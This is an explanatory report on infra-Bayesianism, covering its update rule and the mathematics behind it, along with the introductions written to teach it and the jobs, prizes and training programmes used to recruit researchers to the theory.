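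Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, studied almost the same puzzle with 120 balls. They showed that if an agent has Ellsberg's preferences and sticks to its plans, its updated beliefs must depend on the plan or on the options it had. Their solution uses ordinary probability distributions rather than a-measures. It conditions only some of those distributions, and the plan determines which. When they added a hedging option to both versions of the choice, the two updated sets had no distribution in common.

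### What the general theory adds

In a problem about drawing balls from an urn, anyone can list the outcomes and find the worst case by inspection. But an agent that acts and observes forever has infinitely many possible histories, so almost every step of the calculation needs a theorem.

A newcomer first needs measure theory, which assigns probabilities to sets of histories, such as all those that begin with three heads. A list of probabilities for single histories is useless for an endless series of coin tosses, because every particular sequence has probability zero. Restricting μ to the observed branch, which meant deleting one colour in the urn example, becomes an operation on these measures.

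A newcomer needs topology to understand when two beliefs are close. Under total variation, a common measure of distance, two environments are far apart if they agree for a million steps and then diverge completely. Appel and Kosoy use the weak topology, under which such environments are close, because a learner could hardly tell them apart and rewards in the distant future count for little. The space of histories is compact, which roughly means that a sequence of histories cannot escape to a limit outside the space. This helps ensure that a worst case exists and that an updated set still contains its boundary.

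Different sets of a-measures can give the same lower expectation to every reward function. An agent would never behave differently under two such sets, so they must count as one hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy add to each set every point that would leave all the lower expectations unchanged, then show that any two sets that still differ must give different lower expectations to some reward function. Proofs of this kind rely on separating convex sets in an infinite-dimensional space, for which functional analysis and the Hahn–Banach theorem are useful. The added points can include measures with negative parts, which have no counterpart in the urn calculation.

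Convex analysis lets one describe an infradistribution as a function that takes each reward to its lower expectation, rather than as a set of a-measures. This function is linear for an ordinary probability distribution and concave for an infradistribution, which means that a mixture of two rewards is worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values. Legendre–Fenchel duality translates between the set and the function, and some proofs that would be long for sets take a couple of lines for functions.

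The observation "not yellow" is a sharp event, meaning that each outcome either fits it or doesn't. Any finite record of what an agent has done and seen is also a sharp event. If outcomes vary continuously, the function representing a sharp event may jump from 0 to 1, but the theory only evaluates continuous functions. Appel and Kosoy therefore represent an observation by a function L that can take any value from 0 to 1 and measures how likely each outcome was to produce the observation.

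### Is the heavy mathematics necessary?

A newcomer can skip most of the mathematics for finite problems. The urn needs only two a-measures, one for no black balls and one for no yellow balls, because the worst case is always one of these extremes. Aryal and colleagues built their agent on this principle. For a bandit with one arm, their program records a history as two whole numbers, the pulls and the rewards. It builds beliefs from single a-measures, taking weighted averages for ordinary probabilities and pooling them without weights for uncertainty that the agent should not average over. A second-year student of mathematics or computer science could follow all of this.

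The mathematics of linear robust bandits is harder but still finite-dimensional. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner stores its information about the equations as an ellipsoid. In the simpler of their two algorithms, it plays one arm for a block of n rounds, averages the outcomes and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average falls outside.

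The outline of the regret bound is short. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n blocks can cause an enlargement, and each of those adds at most about n to the regret. The remaining T/n or so blocks add about √n each. The total is roughly n log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) when n is close to T^(2/3). The full proofs also use convex duality, a minimax theorem and a published algorithm for a difficult type of optimisation problem. None of this uses a-measures or the infra-Bayesian update rule.

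The strongest evidence comes from Diffractor and Vanessa, who developed the theory. In 2020 they wrote that they could find no good update rule for a plain set of environments and "had to go further". One of them later acknowledged, in a comment under Abram Demski's advertisement, that the correct rule was already in a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. That paper described beliefs as preferences between actions, without a-measures, but the commenter judged the result equivalent.

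This version of the rule is simple in the urn example. To choose between A and B after hearing "not yellow", the agent compares the complete bets, including what they would have paid on yellow, under its original credal set, and gets 1/3 and 2/3 at once. The a-measures are bookkeeping that lets an agent carry forward only the part of its original belief that still matters.

The claim of equivalence needs a qualification, because Hanany and Klibanoff report that the maximum-likelihood rule from the same 1993 paper leads to a choice that departs from the plan in one of the two versions of their puzzle. That rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the urn, "not yellow" was most probable if there were no yellow balls, so red's probability stays at 1/3 and black's becomes 2/3.

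| Rule | Yellow pays 1: value of A, value of B | Yellow pays 0: value of red, value of black |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1/3, 2/3: choose B | 1/3, 0: choose red |
| Condition every distribution | 1/3, 0: choose A | 1/3, 0: choose red |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3, 2/3: choose B | 1/3, 2/3: choose black |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 1/3, 2/3: choose B | 1, 0 after rescaling: choose red |

Both statements can be true. Gilboa and Schmeidler's general approach fixes what the agent would get on the excluded branch and then compares complete plans, as the infra-Bayesian rule does. Maximum likelihood is the special case where that branch gives the best possible reward, so it works when yellow pays 1 and fails when yellow pays 0. Economists may know Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper better for the special case. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, for example, credits the paper with deriving the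 Dempster–Shafer rule from axioms, and Hanany and Klibanoff note that this rule often coincides with maximum likelihood.

The same author also doubted that a good update rule was essential, and thought that good learning algorithms probably mattered more in practice. It was also unclear how general the sets needed to be. Infra-Bayesian physicalism seemed to work better with a broader class than credal sets, but early results on learning pointed to a narrower one. The author thought the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

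Some of the difficulty comes from how the theory was first presented. The Alignment Forum writer adamShimi called the original sequence dense and its approach "textbook", but did not think it lacked intuition. A textbook order puts the most general definitions first, so readers have to learn about infinite-dimensional spaces before seeing a problem that a three-colour urn could illustrate. Gelb's later introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, avoids this by explaining the theory only in a simpler setting.

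Appel and Kosoy made the mathematics general because in 2020 they did not know which version they would need, and they changed their minds about one basic definition several times. Anyone who wants to work on the foundations or on physicalism still has to learn most of this mathematics. It is mostly optional for work on regret bounds, which most of the recent theorems are about.

### Following, using and proving

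A newcomer may be able to follow the proofs but not use the ideas. Abram Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still didn't feel fluent enough to apply the concepts confidently in his research when they seemed relevant. More topology courses probably wouldn't have solved this, but worked examples might have, because people become fluent by applying definitions to problems whose answers they can check.

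Using the theory also takes judgement that proofs do not provide, as an experiment by Aryal and colleagues illustrates. They gave agents a choice between two arms, one of which produced a reward much more often. In a "risky" world, that arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent assigned a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse possibility.

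When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent assumed that only 1% were, its median regret was 609.6, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The difference is whether the designer was right to refuse to put a probability on the danger, and judging that requires knowing the problem.

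Proving new theorems is harder still, even in a simple setting. The outline of the T^(2/3) bound fits in a paragraph, but improving it to √T took a new idea. Kosoy and Pathak's better algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty that grows as outcomes move away from what the learner expects, and ends a block once the accumulated penalty is large enough rather than after a fixed number of rounds. Each step is easy to check afterwards, but GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

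A newcomer can also ask an AI model to explain a step or work through an example, but choosing which mathematical setting to study is harder to delegate. Kosoy and Pathak had to find out that linear equations and Euclidean balls give a tractable problem, while replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, makes it computationally hard.

The difficulty of formulating and proving new results limits the number of core researchers more than the difficulty of reading the posts does. The SPAR team, for example, could use the theory but proved no new regret bound. Because the theory is also hard to read and use, fewer other alignment researchers can borrow its ideas, criticise it or discover that they want to work on it.

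The prerequisites exclude many people in AI alignment, but they are ordinary for learning theorists. Many learning theorists already know bandits, convex optimisation and probability at the level the recent papers require. COLT accepted Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, so specialists outside the group could evidently assess such work. Economists who study ambiguity know sets of distributions and the worst-case rule, but would have to learn about regret bounds. Mathematical difficulty can therefore explain why few alignment researchers have moved into infra-Bayesianism, but not why so few learning theorists have.

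## Have easier explanations brought more people in?

Easier explanations have helped people understand infra-Bayesianism, and a few of those people have gone on to use it, but the group of core researchers has hardly grown. At least twelve introductions in text, audio or video appeared between January 2021 and December 2025. Most of the people who made them have published no later research on the theory. The best sign of an effect is that the SPAR group, which built the first implementation in 2026, cited Brittany Gelb's introductory posts for its account of the theory.

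### Evidence of a communication problem

When Abram Demski advertised in March 2022 for someone to explain the theory, he had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and he was tempted to call this a "near-universal experience". A few conversations are weak evidence for that, but many of the replies to his post support him. One commenter had given up after the first four posts, went back to them before replying, and still could not say in words what an inframeasure (roughly, a set of a-measures) was. Another gave a short, clear account of sets of distributions and the worst-case rule, but had forgotten why an agent can't simply update each distribution separately, which one of the theory's developers then explained.

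One commenter, a mathematician who had once been excited about rigorous work on alignment, had also given up on learning the theory. The commenter could not tell whether it was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. This is a more serious problem than difficulty alone, because people with the right training have other things to study and need a reason to begin.

The commenters asked for different remedies. One wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave up some generality to convey the main insight. Another wanted a version for lay readers and offered to test drafts. Others suggested an FAQ, worked examples, a recorded talk, or a wiki that many people could improve a little at a time.

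The original posts are long as well as hard. According to the reading times on LessWrong's index of infra-Bayesianism posts, the first three take 82 minutes and their proofs another 153, though proofs take longer to read than ordinary prose. In a notice at the top of their introduction, Kosoy and Appel warn that the sequence uses obsolete notation and is "not optimized for pedagogy", and they now send newcomers to Gelb's posts instead. They also note that some of the sequence's results haven't been written up elsewhere, so a researcher may still have to return to it.

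### The introductions, from 2021 to 2025

The earliest guide, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), came out five months after the founding posts. It was written for people who wanted to read the originals but needed guidance. adamShimi recommended either one quick read or a slow one of between two hours and a whole afternoon. The guide covers nonrealizability, the main definitions and one route through the theory to Newcomb-like problems. It leaves out most of the proofs, and adamShimi says he had trouble with the more abstract parts even with many Wikipedia pages open.

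His most useful simplification is to assume a finite number of possible outcomes. With n outcomes, a measure is a list of n numbers, and an a-measure is that list plus one number for the constant. The infinite-dimensional analysis then becomes ordinary geometry, which a reader can draw for small n.

Two podcast interviews with Kosoy followed. The first, on AXRP (2021), introduces the theory and describes hoped-for uses, such as agents that reason about themselves. The second, which Filan recorded in 2022, reviews the basics and then mainly discusses physicalism. Filan presented the first interview as context for the original sequence, not as a replacement for it. One commenter on Demski's advertisement thought that interview was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on.

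Two written distillations appeared in May 2022. In *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a blogger called Jan used high-school mathematics to work through the update rule. In his example, someone in a dark room has two rival ideas of where their phone is, and then sees a red light blink. The rule includes a quantity g, which in the urn example was the reward that a bet would have paid on the colour the announcement ruled out. Jan describes it more loosely, as how much one cares about regions that the evidence has made unlikely. When he sets g to 0, the update looks much like Bayes' rule applied to each idea separately. When he sets it to 1, the idea that predicted the light badly gains a lot of weight. He admits that he read the original argument for including g at least twice and didn't follow it, so his readers could learn to apply the formula without learning why it has that form.

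Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* focuses on realizability and the decision rule. A reader asked in the comments how the sets of distributions worked and was told that the general framework was "genuinely very complicated".

That September, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod released *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a video series made during a summer research fellowship under Appel's mentorship. They intended it both for people who only wanted to know what the theory was and for people who would go on to the technical material. The first four videos teach the background, and later ones explain where the theory fits in Kosoy's agenda and how it might contribute to an alignment protocol. The series has 140 points (a net count of readers' votes) on LessWrong, compared with 111 for the founding post.

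In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others added $980. Nobody submitted quite what he had asked for, but he gave 75% of the money to David Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (Wentworth 2023, *Result of the Bounty Contest to Explain Infra-Bayes*). Wentworth thought it was the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction to use a substantially different conceptual language from the original. It contains no mathematics, so readers still have to find out which definition corresponds to which idea.

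Two more texts from 2023 were meant to teach that mathematics at different levels. In August, Lorxus published *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a PDF of about 12,000 words for readers with some topology, linear algebra and measure theory. In September, a user called CarolusRenniusVitellius published a companion piece, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, aimed at roughly the level of a high-school probability class. It includes simple exercises with answers at the back, but CarolusRenniusVitellius was still filling in the answers and described the text as "80%-baked".

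Kosoy released video lectures in October 2024. They cover the whole learning-theoretic agenda, so they suit someone considering the wider programme better than someone who only wants to know how credal sets work.

### Gelb's sequence

Gelb's sequence is the most complete introduction, and the one Kosoy and Appel now recommend. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) begins with the reasons for wanting a new theory and uses a small bet to show how a Bayesian can lose money.

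A skilled predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions and will ask a player one of them. The player can bet on the answer or refuse. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks yes and no are equally likely for each question and that his bet cannot change the truth. He expects to gain 5 cents, so he bets.
2. Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's replies, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one.
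3. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. His real expected payoff is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents.
4. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't commit to one view of how Omega picks the question. Her credal set includes every way of picking it. Whatever she bets, some distribution in the set gives her an expected loss, so she refuses and loses nothing.

The example needs no topology, and it gives someone like the hesitant mathematician a reason to continue. It also explained enough for readers to raise objections. One commenter doubted that a learner must be able to compute its hypotheses, and described two that are very hard to compute but easy to tell apart. One hypothesis labels a network with the size of its largest group of mutually connected points, and the other with the size of its largest group of unconnected points. To tell them apart, the learner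 only has to ask about a network of n points in which every pair is connected, because the first hypothesis gives n and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and a machine could learn would contain an exact description of the universe. This exchange is about the theory's assumptions, so it is much more useful to the people developing the theory than a report that someone could not get through the notation.

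The second post, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, teaches the classical theory in the conventions that the later posts need. The third introduces credal sets and defines regret and learnability for them. According to the overview of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the fourth extends Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment whose state changes as the agent acts, by letting each transition have a credal set of possible outcomes. The fifth goes beyond credal sets to treat Newcomb's problem and similar problems as situations that an agent meets repeatedly. The posts don't cover infra-Bayesian physicalism.

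The five main posts take about 79 minutes to read by LessWrong's estimate, only slightly less than the 82 minutes for the first three original posts. The proofs are much shorter, at 24 minutes instead of 153. The 5-to-15-page article that one of Demski's commenters wanted still doesn't seem to exist.

### The textbook, the exercises and the job

In a review of the founding post, Appel described working on a more ambitious explanation, a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and change as the theory did. When a reader who was preparing a curriculum asked for a copy, Appel instead recommended a set of unpublished exercises, which he said were in effect the textbook's exercise section.

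Appel hesitated to publish the exercises without knowing whether they were the right difficulty, and kept sending links to individuals instead. Appel could find out only if someone worked through all of them, which few people had done. The fellowship project that produced the videos published the first sheet in September 2022. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) added proof sketches, definitions and commentary with Larsen's help. Several people tested the problems, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova.

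The sheet leads readers to derive the worst-case rule for themselves. They begin with a function that gives every possible reward a value and has four properties:

- It is concave.
- It never falls when the rewards rise.
- It never changes by more than the rewards do.
- It gives a reward of zero a value of at least zero.

Readers first prove that such a function is the lower boundary of all the "affine" functions (linear functions plus a constant) that lie on or above it, and then that each of those affine functions is an a-measure. Valuing a reward with the original function is therefore the same as taking the reward's lowest value over a set of a-measures. One reader, who posted solutions in the comments, wrote at the end, "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

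At least two people posted substantial solutions to *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, but Appel acknowledged that the sheet was some distance from much of the later work. In it, Appel wrote that more sheets were coming and promised to publish unpolished versions if polished ones didn't appear. LessWrong's index, which runs to late December 2025, lists neither a second sheet nor a textbook.

The job Demski advertised was meant to help with the same projects. The hire would re-explain the theory from the ground up, assist with the textbook and exercises, and edit new posts. The next day, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with an online community of category theorists, remarking that it gave little detail about the topic. Someone later asked under Demski's post whether he had hired anyone who then produced some output, and the answer was "Yes", with no details.

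Gelb is the most likely hire. She says in her first post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) "initially commissioned" the work and that she continued it at CORAL. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI in April 2022, and Parker and Garrod thanked Gelb that September for contributing to their videos. This is all consistent with Gelb being the hire, but none of it mentions Demski's advertisement, and her first post came out more than three years after the advertisement. If she was the hire, the job eventually produced the introduction that the theory's authors recommend, but not the textbook.

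### Who went on to do research

If explaining the theory led people into research, the effect should be clearest among those who explained it, because they had to study the material closely. LessWrong's index allows a rough check of this.

| Explainer | Explanation | Later technical posts in the index |
|---|---|---|
| adamShimi | *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, January 2021 | None |
| Jan | *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, May 2022 | None |
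| Larsen | *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, May 2022 | None under his name alone |
| Parker and Garrod | *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, September 2022 | None under either name alone |
| Matolcsi | *A very non-technical explanation*, April 2023 | None; his technical posts came first |
| Lorxus | *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, August 2023 | An entry for a research prize, September 2023 |
| CarolusRenniusVitellius | *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, September 2023 | None |
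| Gelb | *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, May to December 2025 | The later parts of the sequence itself |

The index doesn't list names for jointly written posts, so it may leave out a few contributions. Lorxus is the only person in the table who wrote an introduction and then submitted separate research, and the index lists nothing by Lorxus after that. Gelb stayed with the subject for years, but she had institutional support to write about it. Matolcsi's introduction came at the end of his work on the theory, two months after he published a long critical review and a technical comparison with classical learning theory in February 2023.

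Readers are harder to trace. Malyasova tested the exercises and in March 2023 published a technical post on fixed points in "mortal population games". She had posted about a related theorem in Bayesian learning before the exercises came out, so the exercises may have helped her but didn't introduce her to the area. Hannah Gabor wrote the 2024 post on infra-Bayesian haggling and later commented on a draft of Gelb's, but nothing public shows how she first learned the theory.

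The SPAR paper is therefore the strongest case, although the team also had a mentor and a structured programme. Gelb's posts probably saved them time, but it is impossible to tell from a list of references whether they would have failed without the posts.

### Explanations of an unfinished theory

Part of the effort has gone into explaining versions of the theory that later changed. The founding sequence replaced Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models". While adamShimi was revising his guide, Kosoy and Appel published another long instalment, which he left out. Parker and Garrod expected one of their videos to be partly out of date by the time people watched it, because it covered an alignment protocol that Kosoy was still changing.

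The original explanation of the "Nirvana trick" is harder than it needs to be now that the theory has changed. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do, but the basic framework only allows environments that react to what the agent actually does. To get around this, the founding posts write a prediction of the agent's policy into each environment and give the agent an enormous reward, called Nirvana, if it ever acts differently. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks an environment with a wrong prediction, and the agent plans as if the predictor were accurate. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly once the mathematics is elegant enough. Someone who learned it in 2020 had to remember it as a special device, and Jan was still hoping to understand it when he stopped.

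Terminology has changed too. The founding posts build their sets from "sa-measures", a-measures that may include some negative parts, and call the agent's hypotheses "belief functions". Gelb writes about credal sets and "crisp causal laws", and her agents minimise losses, whereas those in the earlier posts maximise rewards. A reader who moves from adamShimi's guide to Gelb's posts has to translate several terms to see that many of the ideas are the same.

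These revisions also made better teaching possible, because Gelb knew better than people writing in 2021 which definitions a beginner could skip. But they also meant that volunteers kept having to start again. Between 2021 and 2023, most volunteers wrote separate introductions to the same few ideas and gave much less attention to the material between those ideas and current research. A wiki might have let them build on one another's work.

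### From reading to joining

Becoming useful takes far longer than the hour or two needed to read an introduction. Parker and Garrod report that their team spent about 400 hours learning the theory before they started on the videos, which is five weeks of full-time study each if the two of them split it equally. With Appel as a mentor, this prepared them to explain the basics. Probably few of the people who voted for the series meant to spend that long.

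Gelb's posts generally score lower on LessWrong as the material gets harder. Her post on the motivation for the theory has 57 points. The post on classical reinforcement learning has 29, the next two have 41 each, and the last, on Newcomb's problem, has 16. Votes are a poor measure of reading, and later posts have had less time to collect them. But the scores are consistent with many people wanting to know why the theory exists and only some wanting to learn to use it.

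People who understand infra-Bayesianism may still decide to work on something else. Jan ended his post by writing that he wanted to learn more, but that "timelines are short and there is a lot out there to explore", meaning that he expected advanced AI soon and had other work to consider. A clearer explanation could not have changed those reasons much, and might even help people reach the same decision sooner.

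People who want to contribute then need a problem to work on. In 2020 Appel wrote that there was plenty of "shovel-ready" work and invited readers with the right skills to a group reading on a chat server. Two years later, a commenter on the exercises asked whether a list of open and tractable problems existed, and no reply appears on the page. The commenter also suggested that citable papers might attract more researchers. Kosoy's 2023 account of the agenda discusses open problems, but a newcomer still has to find one of a suitable size and someone willing to check the result.

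There are no published surveys of readers and no figures for how many people finished any of these introductions. Someone who watched the videos and later applied to a training programme wouldn't appear in the index, and the people who wrote introductions were unusually interested to begin with. Explanations also came together with mentors and funding for Parker, Garrod and the SPAR group, so their effects are hard to separate. The small number of recruits is good evidence that explanations alone haven't been enough, but better ones might still make a difference, since newcomers had only partial introductions for most of the period.

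Organisers have started to use the newer material. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, published in December 2025, describes an organiser's attempt to write a high-level guide for participants, which required so much reading and preliminary mathematics that it delayed the start. Next time, the organiser plans to begin with a reading list that links to Gelb's sequence and Appel's exercises. Gelb finished her sequence only that month. Given how long Parker and Garrod needed to learn the basics, a year is too short to expect new theorems from people who began with Gelb's sequence.

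## What have job offers, prizes and training programmes produced?

Since 2022, Kosoy's group and the organisations around it have hired at least three researchers: Vadim Weinstein, Gergely Szucs and Vinayak Pathak. Only Pathak appears to have still been there in October 2026. All three already had research training when they arrived, and there is no public record of a prize, course or fellowship leading anyone to such a job. The training programmes have mostly produced explanatory posts, but the SPAR group also built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026.

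| Attempt | What applicants needed | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| ALTER research post, 2022 | Original theorems | One person hired |
| ALTER prize, 2022–2023 | A difficult theorem or an important new definition | One submission, no award |
| Kosoy's MATS track, from 2023 | Difficult original theorems and answers to selection problems | Scholars who completed at least five projects |
| Learning theory course, spring 2025 | The skills of a mathematics student and answers to two entry questions | Number not public |
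| Kosoy's own programme, summer 2025 | Original theorems and a mathematics test | Nobody, because Kosoy cancelled it |
| PIBBSS fellowship with Kosoy, 2025 and 2026 | Original theorems (2026) | Matthias Mayer in 2025; names for 2026 not public |
| SPAR project, spring 2026 | No research experience under SPAR's general rules | 14 people |

### A job and a prize for people who needed no teaching

ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, which Kosoy posted in April 2022, offered a full-time remote job at 60,000 to 180,000 USD a year. The range was based on the salaries of American academics at all ranks. Applicants needed a record of proving non-trivial original theorems. Kosoy expected most of them to have a PhD in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, but did not require one. The researcher could choose any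 open problem in the agenda, or propose another that Kosoy considered important enough, and had to get results "with minimal or no guidance".

When a reader asked who the ideal hire would be, the answer was "maybe Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis", two well-known theoretical computer scientists. Another reader pointed out that people at that level earn more than the job paid, have tenure and work with excellent graduate students. Such researchers might pass some of the problems to their students or work on them part-time, but were unlikely to leave their jobs.

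People below the required level had few options. One reader, who had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and was working on a master's in computer science, was told that ALTER wanted people "already able to contribute at a very high level", but was offered a separate conversation about funding for further study. Another reader asked how to develop the skills for such work and was advised to go through the original infra-Bayesianism posts, which many people had given up on, and then help write the problem sets.

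The post attracted Weinstein, a mathematician. ALTER reported in its update on the end of 2022 that it had hired him and that he was working with Kosoy. His grant came from FTX, the cryptocurrency company that collapsed in November 2022, and ALTER had to look for replacement funding. At least five people have held a core job since 2020: Weinstein, Kosoy, Appel, Szucs and Pathak.

Weinstein did not co-write any of the five papers on the theory, and by the time of Kosoy's Manifund appeal the group had shrunk to her and Appel. When and why he left is not public. Without knowing his salary or how long he stayed, an outsider can't work out what the hire cost.

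In September 2022, before the collapse, ALTER also announced a prize of 50,000 USD for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. An entry had to contain a new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. The examples of qualifying work included the definition at the centre of infra-Bayesian physicalism and one from Appel's founding post on inframeasures, so entrants in effect had to match some of the best results by the theory's own developers.

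Kosoy would pick three finalists, and four judges would then each give every finalist up to 4 points. The winner needed at least 12 points out of 16.

Kosoy said her "foremost reason" for organising the prize was to recruit for ALTER, where winners could be considered for a research job. She promised no mentorship because she wanted to find people who could work with little guidance, but she expected to be available to comment on well-written proposals. Contestants could also ask her or Appel questions on a chat server.

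ALTER never awarded the prize because it judged the only submission insufficient. That submission was probably the one Lorxus posted in September 2023. Contestants had more than a year, so the deadline was not the problem. One commenter praised the announcement for allowing that much time, and another wrote that they were "far from good enough" to contribute.

A prize of this kind puts almost all the risk on the entrant. Someone new to the theory would have had to learn it, choose a problem and prove something difficult before knowing whether they would earn any money. A mathematician who could do all that could usually find a paid research position instead. ALTER owed nothing unless an entry reached 12 points, but it learned little about whether a paid place with some supervision would have attracted more people.

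The job and the prize both covered more than infra-Bayesianism. Four of the ten open problems in the job advertisement and four of the eight prize topics involve it directly. The others include learning with irreversible mistakes and a mathematical definition of intelligence. A successful recruit might therefore have spent only part of their time on infra-Bayesianism.

### What Kosoy's own mentoring has produced

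Kosoy announced her track at MATS on 31 October 2023, according to her LessWrong profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*. Unlike the job and the prize, the track came with regular supervision. MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists a weekly one-hour group video call, answers on Slack usually within a day or two, and detailed feedback on drafts.

The entry requirements stayed high. Ideal candidates had already proved difficult original theorems, turned vague ideas into precise mathematics and found relevant earlier work on their own. Applicants also had to answer a set of mathematical problems. The page links to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, so applicants could read some objections before committing.

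Kosoy's scholars completed at least five projects, which she later used as a guide to the difficulty of a typical project in her 2025 programme. Such a project would explain an existing idea in the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results. Two posts from 2024 fit this description and may be among the scholars' projects, Hanna Gabor's on infra-Bayesian haggling and another on the time complexity of string machines. Such work is useful to a theory with so many half-written ideas, but it is a smaller advance than a new regret bound. None of the five known core researchers appears to have come from the track.

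In February 2025, Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, proposed a programme for two to four people. The typical applicant would be a PhD student or postdoc who had already proved original theorems, and all applicants would take a mathematics test in April. Those she accepted would receive a stipend from the end of May to the end of August, have weekly video calls with her and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She would do most of the mentoring. The best participants would become leading candidates for any later grants or jobs.

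Kosoy reported in the comments that interest so far was "modest", and asked people who had decided against applying to explain why. Only one commenter answered her on the page, saying they had put off deciding whether to apply until after Szucs's learning theory course, because the timing made the two look loosely connected. The course ran until the week of 21 April and Kosoy planned to close applications on 1 May, so anyone who waited for the course to finish would have had about a week to apply.

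Pathak had already asked to see the list of projects, because applying took a fair amount of time and he wanted to know what he would be working on. Kosoy added nine examples to the post. About half involve credal sets or related objects, including ambidistributions and the "infinitary bridge transform", which belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism.

Kosoy then cancelled the programme for lack of funding and suggested that people apply to work with her at PIBBSS, so it is unclear whether she would have filled her places. Modest interest might still have included two suitable people, and she needed at most four.

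Pathak later joined CORAL. His page in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists six publications from 2020 onwards. Most are in learning theory, and several concern learners that must withstand adversarial changes to their inputs. He had two papers at COLT in 2025, one of them written with Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, who helped develop a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. By 2026 Pathak had also worked on interpreting small language models, so he already had some interest in understanding AI systems.

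His case suggests that an experienced learning theorist can become productive quickly, since his paper with Kosoy took only a few months of research. But he needed much less teaching than a typical beginner, so his success is weak evidence for what mentoring can do. How he was recruited isn't public. He may have stayed in touch after asking about the programme, or met the group at COLT 2025, where Appel presented a paper.

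The PIBBSS fellowship let Kosoy mentor people without organising a programme herself. Mayer worked with her there in 2025. He was not part of CORAL when she described it on Manifund in 2026, and there is no public record of what he did after the fellowship.

Kosoy offered to mentor at PIBBSS again in 2026, in an announcement dated 14 January on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. The requirements were nearly identical to those of the programme she had cancelled, and exceptional fellows had a chance of a further paid fellowship at CORAL. It isn't public whom she took on or whether anyone stayed. Pathak's first months at CORAL may have overlapped with the fellowship, but the acknowledgements in the paper by Kosoy and Pathak list only ARIA and the funder Coefficient Giving, so they give no evidence that he came through PIBBSS.

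### Six weeks of learning theory

Szucs's course in spring 2025 was the only one of these efforts designed for people who could learn the mathematics but had not yet done research. In their announcement, Szucs and his co-organiser, Kōshin, asked for the skills of a university mathematics student, with or without a degree. Szucs, who has a PhD in mathematics from Stanford, gave the lectures. Applicants answered two questions, one fairly straightforward and one hard, so that the organisers could choose a group of similar ability and teach at the right level.

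Each week had a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and a problem set that took about two hours. The organisers emphasised the problem sets because they had seen people learn to use such material by solving problems. Registration cost $200, but participants got back $25 for each week they attended and the last $50 for finishing, so anyone who completed all six weeks paid nothing. ARIA covered the refunds.

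The course taught the background to infra-Bayesianism but not the theory itself. The organisers planned it as a trial for a much longer course, which would eventually have prepared people for questions Szucs had written for a 2024 workshop. It ran for six weeks at four hours a week, a total of 24 hours, while the *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* team needed roughly 400.

The organisers did not repeat the programme, and the numbers of people who enrolled and finished are not public. The recordings are still useful to anyone studying alone, but they can't replace the discussions or a teacher who checks the answers.

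### What the SPAR group built

*SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130 projects for a part-time, remote round from 16 February to 16 May. Applicants did not need research experience, although some projects required particular skills. Paul Rapoport's project had fourteen participants, including people from MIT, the University of Buenos Aires and California State University, Fresno. The largest group Kosoy had planned for 2025 was less than a third of that size. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the project's paper, which has all fourteen participants as joint first authors.

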